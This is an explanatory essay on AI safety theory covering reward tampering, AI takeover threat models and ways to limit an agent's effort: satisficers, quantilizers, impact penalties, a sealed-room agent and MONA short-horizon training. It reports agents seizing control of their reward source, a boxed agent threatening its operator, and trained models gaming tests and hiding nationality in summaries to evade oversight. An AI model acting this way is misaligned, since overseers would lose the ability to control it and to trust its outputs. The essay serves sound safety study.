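Cohen, Hutter and Osborne developed the argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). Michael Cohen explains it in a Hear This Idea podcast interview, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He imagines a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how good the world is. A camera films the display, software reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward. If the agent believes reward comes from the number on the box, it will try to improve the world. But everything it has seen fits equally well with the theory that reward comes from whatever number the camera sees.

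The agent can test this by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, so the agent learns that it can get the most reward by controlling what the camera sees and preventing anyone from ever interfering.

The conclusion needs six assumptions about a very advanced agent:

1. It forms theories about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
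2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands when information is worth having.
3. It doesn't start out convinced that the box theory is far more plausible than the camera theory.
4. Testing the two theories costs it little.
5. Its available actions are rich enough that some plan for taking control of its reward would work, and it can probably find one.
6. It can probably beat weaker opponents, such as people, in any contest that it is possible to win.

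The first four explain how an agent meant to improve the whole world ends up with a goal confined to one camera. The last two concern whether it can get its way. Neither group explains why the agent would want so much in order to guard a camera. Cohen explains this with the same reasoning as in the button example. A comet might come, for instance, and if the agent can reduce the chance of losing its reward over the next million years from one in a million to one in ten million, it will. People count the energy used for this as a loss, but a reward maximiser doesn't, and Cohen thinks it is unclear how to make it do so. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, an article about the paper, describes the result as a competition for energy that could leave people with none to grow food.

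One interviewer suggests that the agent would do better to hack its own memory, which sounds much easier than conquering the world. Cohen replies that this gains the agent very little if somebody notices and switches it off the next day. The agent would still have to protect the altered memory cell from the same threats, with a slightly smaller home region.

### Objections to the assumptions

The assumption that the agent takes the camera theory seriously fails for some systems. A chess program has little reason to consider that it might be on a planet, inside a computer that somebody could tamper with, when "winning brings reward" explains everything more simply. Cohen accepts this but expects the assumption to hold for agents that do varied work in the real world, because they need to understand cameras and computers anyway.

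Designers could try to rule out the camera theory in training. They might hold pieces of paper in front of the camera and press a button to mark those rewards as false. The agent could then conclude that reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. That theory is slightly more complicated than the original, and Cohen thinks enough such moves might make an agent dismiss it, though nobody in the interview claims to know how many would be enough.

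An agent may also not look far enough ahead. If it cares only about its next five rewards, a test that uses up two of them sacrifices much of what it cares about, and a fortress that takes ten years to build is useless. Cohen agrees that a sufficiently short-sighted agent shouldn't behave as he describes, and says he has designed another agent that deliberately violates the assumption about rational planning. He thinks normal progress in reinforcement learning seems likely to produce agents that do plan rationally, unless people make a special effort of that kind. He makes no such prediction about how far ahead agents will look, and points out that people already train short-sighted ones.

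A deeper objection is that agents trained with reward needn't have reward as their goal. Alex Turner, whose power-seeking theorems came up earlier, argues this in the post *Reward is not the optimization target*. One of the interviewers compares this to dog breeding. If a breeder keeps choosing the dog that does a trick best, later dogs may be excellent at the trick without ever learning that anyone was choosing. In the same way, reward may shape what an agent does without becoming its goal.

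Cohen answers with the example of an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another. It can't know in advance what each game requires, so it has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what to aim for, and it can tamper with that evidence. He also doubts that an agent could get far more reward than any person without trying to. The first answer seems strong for agents that must work out new goals as they go, but weaker for an agent that learned one fixed job in training and never consults a score again. Such an agent might still have a local goal, but that goal would be about the job.

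Taking over the world may be too difficult. One interviewer points out that large groups of people have tried and failed. Cohen agrees that it is hard, and thinks agents capable of it could be as much as 80 years away, though he considers that unlikely. He expects weaker agents to behave well because people would shut them down if they did anything that looked bad. If so, good behaviour by weaker agents is poor evidence of how stronger ones would behave.

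Other advanced agents, including ones that people had built as guards, might stand in the way. Cohen thinks a much stronger agent could offer the guards maximum reward for ever if they didn't interfere, and that they would have no reason to refuse. He also expects two equally strong agents to cooperate, since one comet defence can protect both of their rewards. He may be too confident about that. An agent that goes to great lengths to remove a one-in-a-million risk from comets should worry at least as much about an equally strong partner, which by the contest formula would have an even chance of winning a fight between them. A deal might still be better than a fight, but each agent would have a reason to keep arming.

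Designers can also consider goals other than maximising the reward signal. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* describes agents for which tampering is not a useful means to their goals. Another proposed agent treats its observations as evidence about a utility function it doesn't yet know, instead of trying to maximise them. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* answers Ring and Orseau by defining utility over the agent's model of the world, so that the agent gains nothing by feeding itself false inputs. This requires an accurate model, but an inaccurate one also causes simpler problems, as in the paper's example of somebody who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

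These designs can stop an agent from replacing its assigned goal with a number in a memory cell, but they don't change how much it would do for the assigned goal. If that goal is to keep one real button pressed for as long as possible, the agent still has a reason to store fuel to keep it pressed and to guard it against every rival within reach.

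## What makes a local goal stop paying for more

An agent that could always use more resources will still stop gathering them if getting the next unit would do its aims more harm than good. Distance, delay, the danger of a fight and the agent's other aims can all make this happen. They may stop the agent early or only after it has used up everything nearby, a difference that is important to anyone living near the home region.

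### The cost of bringing things home

An agent that wants paperclips anywhere can turn a distant asteroid into paperclips on the spot. The warehouse agent has to bring the asteroid's carbon home, send energy home, or use the asteroid where it is. Using it there works well when the agent needs only information, since a computer beside another star can work out how to stack diamonds and radio back the answer. But making diamonds takes carbon and keeping a button pressed takes power, so a local agent has to bring home much of what it wants.

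If the cargo is hydrogen, fusing it yields about 0.7 per cent of its mass-energy. Accelerating it to a tenth of the speed of light takes about 0.5 per cent of its mass-energy, and braking at the other end takes the same amount, so the trip uses more energy than the cargo yields. At a hundredth of the speed of light, the trip uses only 0.01 per cent, and the cargo yields 70 times the energy needed to move it. The break-even speed is a little over 8 per cent of the speed of light.

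The loss at high speed would deter the agent if the energy had to come from home. But hydrogen near a distant star is useless to a local agent while it stays there, so the agent can burn part of it to move the rest. An ideal fusion rocket expels its spent fuel at about 12 per cent of the speed of light. The last column of the table shows how much of the original hydrogen such a rocket could deliver after speeding up and braking, though real engines would deliver less.

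| Cruising speed, as a share of light speed | Energy to launch and brake, as a share of the cargo's mass-energy | Fusion energy in the cargo, as a multiple of that | Share of the hydrogen that arrives if the rocket burns its own cargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.7 | 18% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 70 | 84% |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 7,000 | 98% |

Even in the top row, the home region gains 18 kg of hydrogen from every 100 kg that would otherwise have been useless to the agent. Hauling wastes much of a distant supply, but the agent still has a reason to take it unless building and sending the rocket uses more than the rocket brings back.

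### How far a shipment can come

Slow transport wastes less fuel, but distant galaxies are moving away as the universe expands, so a shipment that travels too slowly never arrives. Heyl (2005), in *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel*, calculated that a rocket constantly accelerating as hard as gravity pulls at the Earth's surface could reach galaxies at a redshift of 1.7 on a one-way trip, but only 0.65 if it had to come back. Redshift measures how much the expansion has stretched a galaxy's light, and it increases with distance. Having to return halves the distance the rocket can reach, as measured between the galaxies today, so the region it can fetch things from has an eighth of the volume of the region it can reach one way.

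An agent can reach only a finite supply of resources, even if it never has to return. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) estimates that probes travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light could reach about 1.9 × 10^50 kg of stars, roughly the mass of 10^20 Suns. At half the speed of light, they could reach about one thirty-sixth as much.

The paper also estimates how much matter would remain after being hauled back. With a perfect rocket that turns mass into light for thrust, 35 per cent of the mass within range would arrive, and the journey would use up the rest. Allowing for the expansion of the universe during an outward trip at the speed of light reduces the share to 7.7 per cent. Neither figure includes braking. The smaller haul would still be about 2,700 times the mass of a large supercluster of galaxies, though it would fall by a factor of about a hundred if the agent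 couldn't use thin gas and dark matter to power the move. The agent could instead turn distant matter into radiation and beam it home, but half would have to go in the opposite direction to balance the momentum, and the expansion would weaken the rest on the way.

Hooper (2018), in *Life Versus Dark Energy*, studied a slower scheme in which a civilisation builds a shell around each star to collect its light, then uses that energy to push the star home. If all the light went into motion, a star like the Sun would reach about 1.2 per cent of the speed of light after a billion years. Stars much heavier than the Sun burn out before they arrive, and very light ones are too dim to outrun the expansion, so the best targets have between a fifth of the Sun's mass and the Sun's full mass. The civilisation could collect such stars from up to about 160 million light-years away if their top speed were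 a tenth of the speed of light, or about 65 million if it were a hundredth. Hooper estimates that, at the higher speed, the starlight available to our group of galaxies 30 billion years from now would be several thousand times what it would otherwise have been.

He leaves it to the civilisation to work out how to move the stars. Reflecting a star's light in one direction would bring the Sun to only about 20 km per second after a billion years, so the scheme also has to throw out part of a star's mass. *Securing Fuel for Our Frigid Cosmic Future* (2018) objects that we know of no technology for moving stars, and that Sun-like stars shine for only about ten billion years. It suggests that a civilisation should migrate to a rich cluster of galaxies, where gravity already holds a lot of matter together, and move from one long-lived dwarf star to the next. That is good advice for a civilisation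 that can live anywhere, but the warehouse agent can't follow it unless its designer defined the home region so that it moves with the building.

These estimates differ greatly, and all of them assume technology that nobody has. Distance can stop a local agent from collecting more resources, but an agent as capable as the civilisation in even the most cautious estimate would collect stars from tens of millions of light-years away.

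### Impatience

Exponential discounting largely cancels out of the decision to expand when the delay between sending a probe and using what it finds is always the same. This is roughly true for an agent that builds paperclips wherever its probes land. For a local agent, the delay grows with distance because it has to bring everything home.

Discounting can greatly limit how far an agent should go for resources. Suppose the agent discounts at 1 per cent a year, and a probe eventually brings back a billion times the resources used to send it. The agent should send the probe only if discounting over the whole trip reduces the value of those resources by less than a factor of a billion, so the trip can last at most about 2,070 years. If the probe travels at a tenth of the speed of light in both directions, it can only go to stars within about 100 light-years. Even if it brought back 10^20 times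 the resources used, the limit would only rise to about 230 light-years.

Even an extremely patient agent would have little reason to make the longest trips. Heyl calculates that a return trip covering 90 per cent of the greatest possible distance would take about a century for the traveller, while 36 billion years passed at home. At a discount rate of one part in a billion per year, cargo brought back from that trip would be worth about 2 × 10^-16 of its value on the day of departure.

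Time discounting can keep a local agent out of other galaxies, and perhaps out of most of our own, but a radius of 100 light-years still includes the Earth, the Sun and thousands of other stars. The forest next to the warehouse would be safe only if the agent were so short-sighted that nothing it could do with the wood would benefit it soon enough. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a day, it would still wait more than five years for the same billion-to-one return. Impatience can also make the agent more dangerous to its neighbours, because it has more reason to take whatever is closest and less reason to slow down for anyone's sake.

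Waiting can reduce the resources an agent needs. Erasing a bit takes less energy when the surroundings are colder, and the universe is cooling. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* estimates that the same energy could eventually support up to 10^30 times as many computations as it can now. By that estimate, the mass of the Earth would power more computation in the distant future than burning the whole observable universe would today. A local agent that needed a fixed number of calculations and had no deadline could therefore wait instead of expanding, but one that wanted as many calculations as possible would still need to gather its fuel early.

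### The risk of losing what it has

Expansion can fail, and it can provoke resistance from people or machines that would otherwise have ignored the warehouse. Tarsney's result implies that an expected-utility maximiser still expands if the risk is small enough and the position it might reach is more powerful in every direction.

How small depends on how well the agent is already doing. Let s be its chance of success if it stays put, S its chance from the powerful position, and p the risk that the attempt ruins everything. The attempt is worthwhile only if

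p < 1 − s/S

Suppose gaining power would raise an agent's chance of success to 99.9 per cent. An agent that starts at 50 per cent should accept almost a 50 per cent risk of ruin to gain it. One that starts at 99 per cent should accept a risk of about 0.9 per cent, and one that starts at 99.8 per cent only about 0.1 per cent. Many local goals are already likely to succeed. For example, an agent guarding a button in a locked shed, which nobody has any reason to touch, has much more to lose from a war than to gain.

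Tarsney also shows that the kind of power an agent wants depends on how easily its goal is satisfied. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out one, leaving the other nine equally likely. In position B, it can make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. If the agent dislikes only one outcome, A guarantees success, while B leaves a 1 in 12 chance of failure. If it likes only one outcome, its chance of success is 11 per cent in A and 25 per cent in B. So no ranking of positions by power can predict the choice of every agent whose goals are unknown.

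The designer of a local goal knows what the goal is, and so can judge how easy it is to satisfy. The button agent is easy to satisfy if the button would stay pressed in most situations, so it mainly wants power to prevent a few specific accidents. An agent that wants the warehouse packed perfectly with diamonds is hard to satisfy, because almost no ordinary course of events produces that, so it has much more to gain from being able to rearrange the world.

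Near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty, is attractive to both. Tarsney expects it to tempt most expected-utility maximisers unless their prospects without it are already very good or the downsides of seeking it are very large. He leaves open how often an agent would try when its chance of success was limited and failure would leave it much worse off. That question matters most for whether risk deters agents from seeking power.

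Of all the natural costs, risk is the most likely to stop an agent early, while it is still close to home. But the risk depends on other people being able to resist. As the agent grows stronger, p falls, and an agent that turned down a gamble at a 1 per cent risk may accept it at one in a million. Risk is also a weaker deterrent when the agent's prospects at home are poor. An agent that expects people to close the warehouse next year has a low s and much less to lose.

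### Wanting several things at once

An agent with other goals, like the broom that also wanted candles, uses fewer resources on the warehouse, but its total use falls only if some of those goals favour leaving things as they are. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares compare two human preferences. A diver who runs out of air will fight to reach the surface, but once there does not want an ever-growing stock of oxygen. The wish to make the world better has no such end point, so a person with both preferences can never be fully satisfied.

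They expect the same of advanced AI. If a system has many strange preferences and even one is never quite satisfied, it will have a use for all the resources left over. They add that checking that a goal has been met and defending the result could have the same effect, even in a machine that cared only about painting one particular car red.

Carlsmith, a philosopher who criticised the book in an essay for his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, questions both steps of this argument. A system with alien motives needn't have many of them, since it might care only about some odd version of reward. More importantly, one open-ended preference gives an AI a reason to seize power, but other considerations can outweigh that reason if the preference is weak. The AI may be content with its best peaceful option, object to the methods it would have to use, or want to avoid a failed attempt.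 Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume that taking over would have almost no downside for the AI, so that any benefit would justify it.

In the inequality above, they assume that p is close to zero. That may be fair for a machine far more powerful than everyone else combined, and Carlsmith accepts that such a machine would have little reason to fear failure. He also accepts that its own objection to particular methods might not stop it, because an agent that refuses to lie may find a way to take over without lying. His criticism is strongest for systems of intermediate ability, which would face real opposition and have fewer ways to take over.

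Part of his criticism doesn't apply to a purely local agent. Such an agent has no objection to any method, because its utility function doesn't include methods. Only its present prospects and the risk of failure can restrain it, and both depend on circumstances.

### Would a satisfied agent leave others alone?

According to Benson-Tilsen and Soares, the physicist Frank Tipler claims that resources are so abundant that powerful agents will leave humanity alone. They reply that an agent can mine both the asteroids and the Earth, so Tipler would have to show that stripping the Earth would use up more resources than it yielded. They doubt that it would, because each square metre of land receives about 10^7 joules of sunlight a day and holds about 10^8 joules of chemical energy in living things.

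Those figures support the reply, but they also show how little is at stake for the agent. The chemical energy over all the world's land comes to about 1.5 × 10^22 joules, which the Sun gives off in about 40 millionths of a second.

The location of the home region also matters. For a warehouse on Earth, the nearest forest is among the easiest supplies to get, even though distant stars are abundant. For a home region in the asteroid belt, the forest isn't worth burning, because lifting a kilogram of wood out of Earth's gravity takes about 63 million joules and burning it releases less than 20 million. Seawater would still be worth hauling, because its hydrogen can fuse. So the energy needed for hauling protects people from a local agent only when its home region is far from them, but designers will usually want results close to where people live.

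Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even an AI that could be fully satisfied would probably be bad for people. It might need a whole solar system or galaxy to be satisfied. It might see people as a threat, particularly if they could build a rival machine. Or it might make the Earth uninhabitable because it started there. They compare this with the decline of chimpanzees, which many people like and very few want to harm. People wanted land and timber, and they could take the chimpanzees' forest without giving up any territory. Soares adds in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an agent could kill everyone on Earth without touching it, because collecting all the Sun's light would freeze the planet.

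The threat from rivals gives even a satisfied agent a motive to act far from home. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* describes civilisations that stay at home because their bounded utility functions can eventually be satisfied there, and notes that this is risky if others expand. The strength of the motive depends on whether the agent and its neighbours want any of the same things. Tarsney points out that power needn't come at other people's expense. In his example, friends ordering a pizza are all willing to accept whatever any one of them suggests, so each has complete power over the toppings. An agent that wants one warehouse full could get on nearly as well with people who have no use for the warehouse, as long as they didn't need the same carbon.

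The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Soares's post, guesses that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing everyone. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month, which would lose it very little of the reachable universe. If sparing people takes so few resources, a slight preference for or against their survival would matter more than the resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people readily give up more than that for animals, distant strangers and the good treatment of fictional characters.

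Christiano thought an AI takeover had around a 50 per cent chance of killing billions, rather than being nearly certain to. Rival AIs might be fighting each other, and in a war a few days' delay can decide who gets the resources. A weak AI might kill people because it had no safer way to win. An AI might also have some particular use for the Earth, or discount the future so steeply that it wouldn't accept even a month's delay.

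Soares answers that he was describing an AI with no concern for people at all. He says that making an AI care even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. He considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans. But he thinks it might then replace people with a version it liked better, much as people who set out to preserve nature might redesign it to suit their own taste.

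An agent with a purely local goal is the kind Soares describes, because its utility function gives no weight to people outside the home region. Christiano's slight preference would have to come from something other than the local goal, such as a term the designer adds or a side effect of training. If his estimate is right, the preference could be extremely small and still protect people, as long as it favoured letting them go on living as they do now.

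But Christiano's estimate compares the Earth with everything an AI might reach in the universe, and a local agent may be able to use far less than that. If impatience or the difficulty of hauling material confined it to the solar system, the Earth would make up about one part in 330,000 of the available mass, and sparing it would mean giving up a share thousands of times larger than he assumes. If the agent could use only what was on the Earth, leaving people enough to live on might mean giving up a large part of its supply. Anything that limits where an agent can get resources, without reducing how much it wants, makes what its neighbours need a larger share of what it can get. An agent that already has all it can use gives up nothing by sparing its neighbours, unless it thinks they might threaten the warehouse.

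## Ways to limit the effort as well as the area

Distance, delay and danger depend on circumstances that a designer may not control. A designer can instead try to build the limit on effort into the agent, by changing how it chooses a plan or the goal that the plan is meant to achieve.

### Accepting a plan that is good enough

A satisficer accepts any plan that meets a set standard instead of looking for the best one. A broom that has to fill a cauldron by one o'clock could accept any plan with at least a 95 per cent chance of making the cauldron at least 90 per cent full. The 90 per cent threshold removes the reason to measure the water ever more exactly, and the 95 per cent threshold removes the reason to keep raising the chance of success. If fetching a few pails gives a 97 per cent chance, that plan is good enough. A plan with a hundred cameras and a 99.99 per cent chance is also acceptable,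 but the broom has no reason to prefer it. This limits effort in a way that a home region and a deadline do not, because the broom no longer has a reason to keep looking for better plans.

The rule limits how much success the agent needs, but not how many resources it uses. The plan with the cameras is still acceptable, and so is one that floods the workshop or one that wrecks the town after one o'clock. The broom carries out whichever acceptable plan it finds first. It will probably use the pails if it starts its search with the plans that use the least, but it may not if it starts with those that are shortest to describe, because a destructive plan like "open the dam" has a very short description.

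A finite requirement can also be enormous. By the simple contest formula, an agent needs 19 times its rival's resources for even a 95 per cent chance of keeping its home region. The designer must also specify in advance what the agent should do if no available plan meets the standard. If the instruction is to take whichever plan comes closest, the agent becomes a maximiser again in those cases.

The limit has to hold inside the agent as well. Yudkowsky, in *Limited AGI* (2017), describes the goal as an AI that attempts only a bounded amount at every level of its internal organisation. A broom could accept the first adequate plan for the cauldron while one of its subroutines searched for the most efficient possible use of memory, and that subroutine might always have a use for more hardware. Yudkowsky lists this as an obstacle to limiting an AI at all. More materials and better thinking help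 with so many subproblems that a designer would have to remove the incentive to seek them throughout the system.

### Lazy agents and hard-working servants

A satisficer can also meet its standard by building a maximiser. A machine that works as hard as possible to fill the cauldron will very probably get it 90 per cent full, so building one is an acceptable plan. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument against relying on lazy AI in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, another online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine somebody who hates work and sees a reasonable chance to create a servant who will do all of it from then on. Even a person who doesn't mind work, and stops when the job is done, may find it about as easy to build the servant as to do the job. So a limit on the agent's own effort doesn't limit the effort others make on its behalf.

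They add that a fixed amount of effort goes further as an agent becomes more capable. They ask people who claim to have no vast ambitions whether they would consider a reliable genie's offer to wipe out malaria. An AI limited to an hour's work may change very little now, but a great deal once it can redesign an industry in an hour.

Developers could try to train a system out of both habits with practice problems that penalise it for doing more than the job needs. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that this would be a superficial fix that would not last in a system able to cure cancer and modify itself. They think that "push on the world in this direction" is a simpler and more stable way to plan than "push a little, but not too much, and don't build anything that pushes harder". They base this on what they see as a recurring lesson of past research, and offer no experiment. The point about servants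 has better support, because it follows from the acceptance rule, but it shows only that a satisficer may build a maximiser. How likely this is depends again on how the satisficer searches.

### Choosing at random from the better ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed an agent called a quantilizer, which is much less likely to pick an extraordinary plan. The designer supplies a distribution of ordinary actions, such as the things people might do if given the job, each weighted by its likelihood. The agent ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random using the same weights.

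Suppose that human apprentices told to fill the cauldron behave as follows. The numbers are made up.

| What an apprentice does | How often | Chance of a full cauldron |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up early | 30% | 10% |
| Fills it and leaves | 50% | 95% |
| Fills it and checks it later | 19.999% | 99% |
| Seizes the town's water supply | 0.001% | 99.9999% |

A maximiser choosing from these four options would seize the water supply. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the best tenth of the distribution, which is almost entirely "fills it and checks it later".

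| q | Chance of a full cauldron | Chance of seizing the water supply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies the apprentices) | 70.3% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.5 | 96.6% | 1 in 50,000 |
| 0.1 | 99.0% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 99.0% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.00001 | 99.9999% | certain |

A q of 0.1 already gives almost all of the benefit. Lowering q to 0.01 multiplies the danger by ten and barely improves the result.

A quantilizer takes any action at most 1/q times as often as the ordinary distribution does, according to *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019). MIRI reports Taylor's proof that the expected harm from relying on a 0.1-quantilizer is therefore at most ten times that from relying on the ordinary distribution. The same limit makes delegation unlikely. If one apprentice in a billion would build a maximiser to fill the cauldron, a 0.1-quantilizer would do so at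 most once in a hundred million times.

Many plans can score equally once a goal has saturated, so the way ties are broken matters. Carey allows the agent to rank tied actions in any order. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a definition that divides the probability among tied actions according to how common they are, which keeps rare, extravagant plans rare even when they score as well as modest ones.

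### Where quantilizers fail

The bound on harm assumes that an action's unstated effects are harmful, or at least that their benefits are limited. Suppose half of apprentices' actions have an unstated benefit of 100, and the other half do unstated harm of 100. Ordinary behaviour then does no harm on average. But if the harmful half scores higher on the stated goal, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 picks only from that half and does harm of 100 every time. Carey proves that if unstated effects can be good or bad without limit, only exact imitation of the ordinary distribution has any guarantee.

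Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple games where the score given to the agent differed from what the designer wanted. In a pinball game, for example, an agent could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer considered cheating. In all three games, agents that maximised the given score did badly by the designer's measure, and quantilizers did better. Compared with imitating human players, however, quantilizers did clearly better in only one game, with q = 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two. The guarantee applied only in pinball, which was not the game where quantilizers did best.

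The method is also weak when an agent makes many decisions in a row, as MIRI notes. Suppose a harmful scheme has six steps, and an apprentice who reaches any step takes it one time in ten. Apprentices then complete the scheme one time in a million. If each step is also the highest-scoring action at that point, a 0.1-quantilizer that chooses afresh each time always takes all six. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions in a world with finitely many states, assuming that hidden costs are independent. It finds that computing such a policy is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

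A quantilizer's safety depends on the distribution of actions it samples from. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten one, and then raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. A designer can watch apprentices fill a cauldron, but nobody has ever kept a button pressed for a billion years, so that task has no ordinary behaviour to sample. Ambitious goals raise a similar difficulty, because if ordinary people would succeed at a task one time in a billion, a quantilizer needs a q of about a billionth to succeed reliably, and the bound then allows a billion times the harm of ordinary behaviour.

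### Lowering the score for side effects

A quantilizer makes extreme plans rare, whereas an impact penalty makes them score badly. The agent maximises

U − λ × impact

where λ sets how much each unit of side effects lowers the score. According to Yudkowsky, a successful penalty would make an AI not want to carry out larger-scale plans. The penalty gives each unit of resources a cost, which a local goal on its own often lacks, so the earlier limit on spending for bounded scores applies.

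The penalty weight λ is hard to choose. If a full cauldron is worth 1 and filling it unavoidably causes five units of impact, any λ above 0.2 makes the broom do nothing. For a running total, such as the number of diamonds ever made in a warehouse, a penalty that grows in proportion to output either prevents any production or never stops it. The designer would need a penalty that grows faster than the total.

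The designer also has to define impact. If impact means any difference from how the world was when the agent started, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that would have happened anyway, such as a tree losing its leaves. Comparing the actual world with one in which the agent did nothing avoids this problem, but it gives the agent a reason to cancel the results of its own success. If Mickey would have spent the afternoon carrying water and is now free, the broom can lower its impact by keeping him busy some other way. Similarly, if an agent cures somebody of a fatal disease, the patient's continued life may be most of the agent's impact, which would give the agent a reason to end that life.

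A third definition counts changes in the agent's ability to achieve a wide range of other goals. This directly targets stockpiling, because a fleet and a power station help with almost any goal. An agent could get around it by giving the fleet to a helper it has built, so that its own abilities stay the same.

Keeping impact low can become a goal that the agent never finishes. The broom can't be certain that its trip to the well will have no further consequences, so it may watch the well, the path and anyone who saw it pass. If the definition of impact counts the watching too, the broom stops when another precaution would cause more impact than it would prevent. But the definition doesn't limit the use of any resource it leaves out. If the designer counts only side effects in the town, the broom can still build any number of observatories on the Moon to keep watch.

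A definition of impact can also be too detailed. Moving one pail of water disturbs the air, and after some weeks the weather may be different everywhere. If every displaced raindrop counts, almost any action has nearly the maximum impact, so the penalty is about the same for fetching water from a well as for seizing the water supply.

### A deadline behind a locked door

A time limit can also restrict effort, if nothing outside can affect the score until the time is up. Cohen and colleagues designed a sealed-room agent that works this way. It runs on a computer in a closed room with a human operator, and it can only show text on a screen. The operator types text back and gives a reward between 0 and 1. Pressing the button to open the door ends the session and sets all remaining rewards to zero before the door unlocks.

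The agent chooses its actions to maximise reward in the present session. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then all the rewards of that session are fixed, so gaining control of something outside, such as a power station, can't increase them. The design needs both a locked room and an end to the session. If the agent had an open internet connection, it could use outside resources before the session ended. It could also get outside help if the session didn't end when the operator left, by persuading the operator to go out and bring it back.

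The proof assumes that no information can leave the room. Cohen and colleagues sketch a glass box inside two concrete ones, with near-vacuums between the layers and a metal cage to block radio signals. If air leaks into either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation, with the operator inside. The proof also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer, and that the true description of the world is among the theories the agent considers. Meeting that last condition requires the agent to consider so many theories that no real computer could run it.

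The remaining assumption concerns a doubt like the one about the camera. The agent might suspect that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds, and that somebody outside could change that number later. Nothing it has seen rules this out. Cohen and colleagues therefore make the agent favour theories that need little memory to predict rewards during a session, because simulating a room should take less memory than simulating the room and the world around it. They assume that every sufficiently accurate theory in which outside events influence the session's rewards needs more memory than the true one. As preliminary evidence, they compare ten programs for simulated control tasks and find that programs for larger environments tend to use more memory.

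Under these assumptions, the agent almost certainly ends up with theories that give it no reason to act outside, provided the penalty on memory is severe enough. The proof doesn't show how long this takes. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent will learn early that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knows enough about the outside to make plans for it.

An agent that wants nothing from outside its area can still cause harm beyond it. It gains by giving the operator a convincing answer, even a wrong one. It could also threaten to cause damage outside unless it got a high reward, and it would have no reason to call off the threat afterwards. Cohen and colleagues reply that the agent can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. This doesn't address the case where the operator believes bad advice and acts on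 it.

### Short horizons in training

The sealed-room agent is far too slow to build, but developers can shorten the period over which training rewards a system. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a way to do this without making the system useless at long jobs. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards that follow an action, so an agent can learn to do something now because it pays later. Their method trains each action only on

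immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The system can still learn plans with many steps, but only steps that the overseer expects to help.

One of their tests resembles the camera argument. An agent on a grid has to push one of two blocks into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it detects a block going in. An agent trained with a long enough horizon learns to cover the camera's view with one block and then push both into the hole. With a horizon of one step, covering the camera earns no reward, so the agent doesn't learn to do it.

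In the other two tests, the agents were versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024, and each task had two steps. In the first task, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct tests that were so easy that bad programs could pass them. The short-horizon version scored lower in training but wrote better programs. In the second task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. Ordinary training taught it to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary, while the short-horizon version made decisions that didn't depend on nationality.

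The overseer must judge a plan by whether it looks good, not by how it turns out. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what a fixed copy of the model did with each summary, the hidden signals came back. The method also doesn't prevent cheating in a single step or remove long-term aims that a system has picked up outside this training. It probably reduces performance too. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a winning move that experts at first took for a blunder, and an overseer who shared their view would have discouraged it. Farquhar and colleagues present the method as preparation for much more capable systems and don't recommend it for today's.

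*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) favours giving an agent a short horizon over making it optimise less strongly in general. It expects weaker optimisation to reduce the agent's ability to plan and act at everything, whereas a short horizon needn't hurt performance over short periods. But an agent that guards a button and is also rewarded for its overseer's approval could still learn to start building a fortress that takes ten years, if the overseer approved of fortresses.

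### Agents that act only when something is out of range

A homeostatic agent has several drives. Each switches on when some quantity leaves an acceptable range and switches off when it returns. When water runs low, the agent gets more and then stops. The range also has an upper limit, so the agent avoids overfilling, which the rule "at least 90 per cent full" allows. Researchers have begun to test language models on balancing tasks of this kind.

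Those who favour such agents say they are easier to live with. A thirsty agent will predictably cause trouble for whoever stands between it and the water and leave people alone the rest of the time, whereas a maximiser might cooperate for decades and then turn on its partners for a tiny improvement in its long-run total.

Critics argue that if the agent tries to make it less likely that the water will ever run low, it has a reason to build reservoirs, guard them and remove anyone who might drain them, which makes it in effect a maximiser. The upper end of the range doesn't prevent this, because the agent can fill reservoirs while keeping the water in its own tank within the range. If the agent ignores the future and only corrects what has already gone wrong, critics doubt that it can be very capable.

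Defenders answer that an agent can take a middle course, acting when it predicts that a quantity will leave its range and stopping once the predicted risk falls to a threshold, rather than minimising the risk. The agent also has other drives, and defenders see no reason why training should make one drive dominate the rest.

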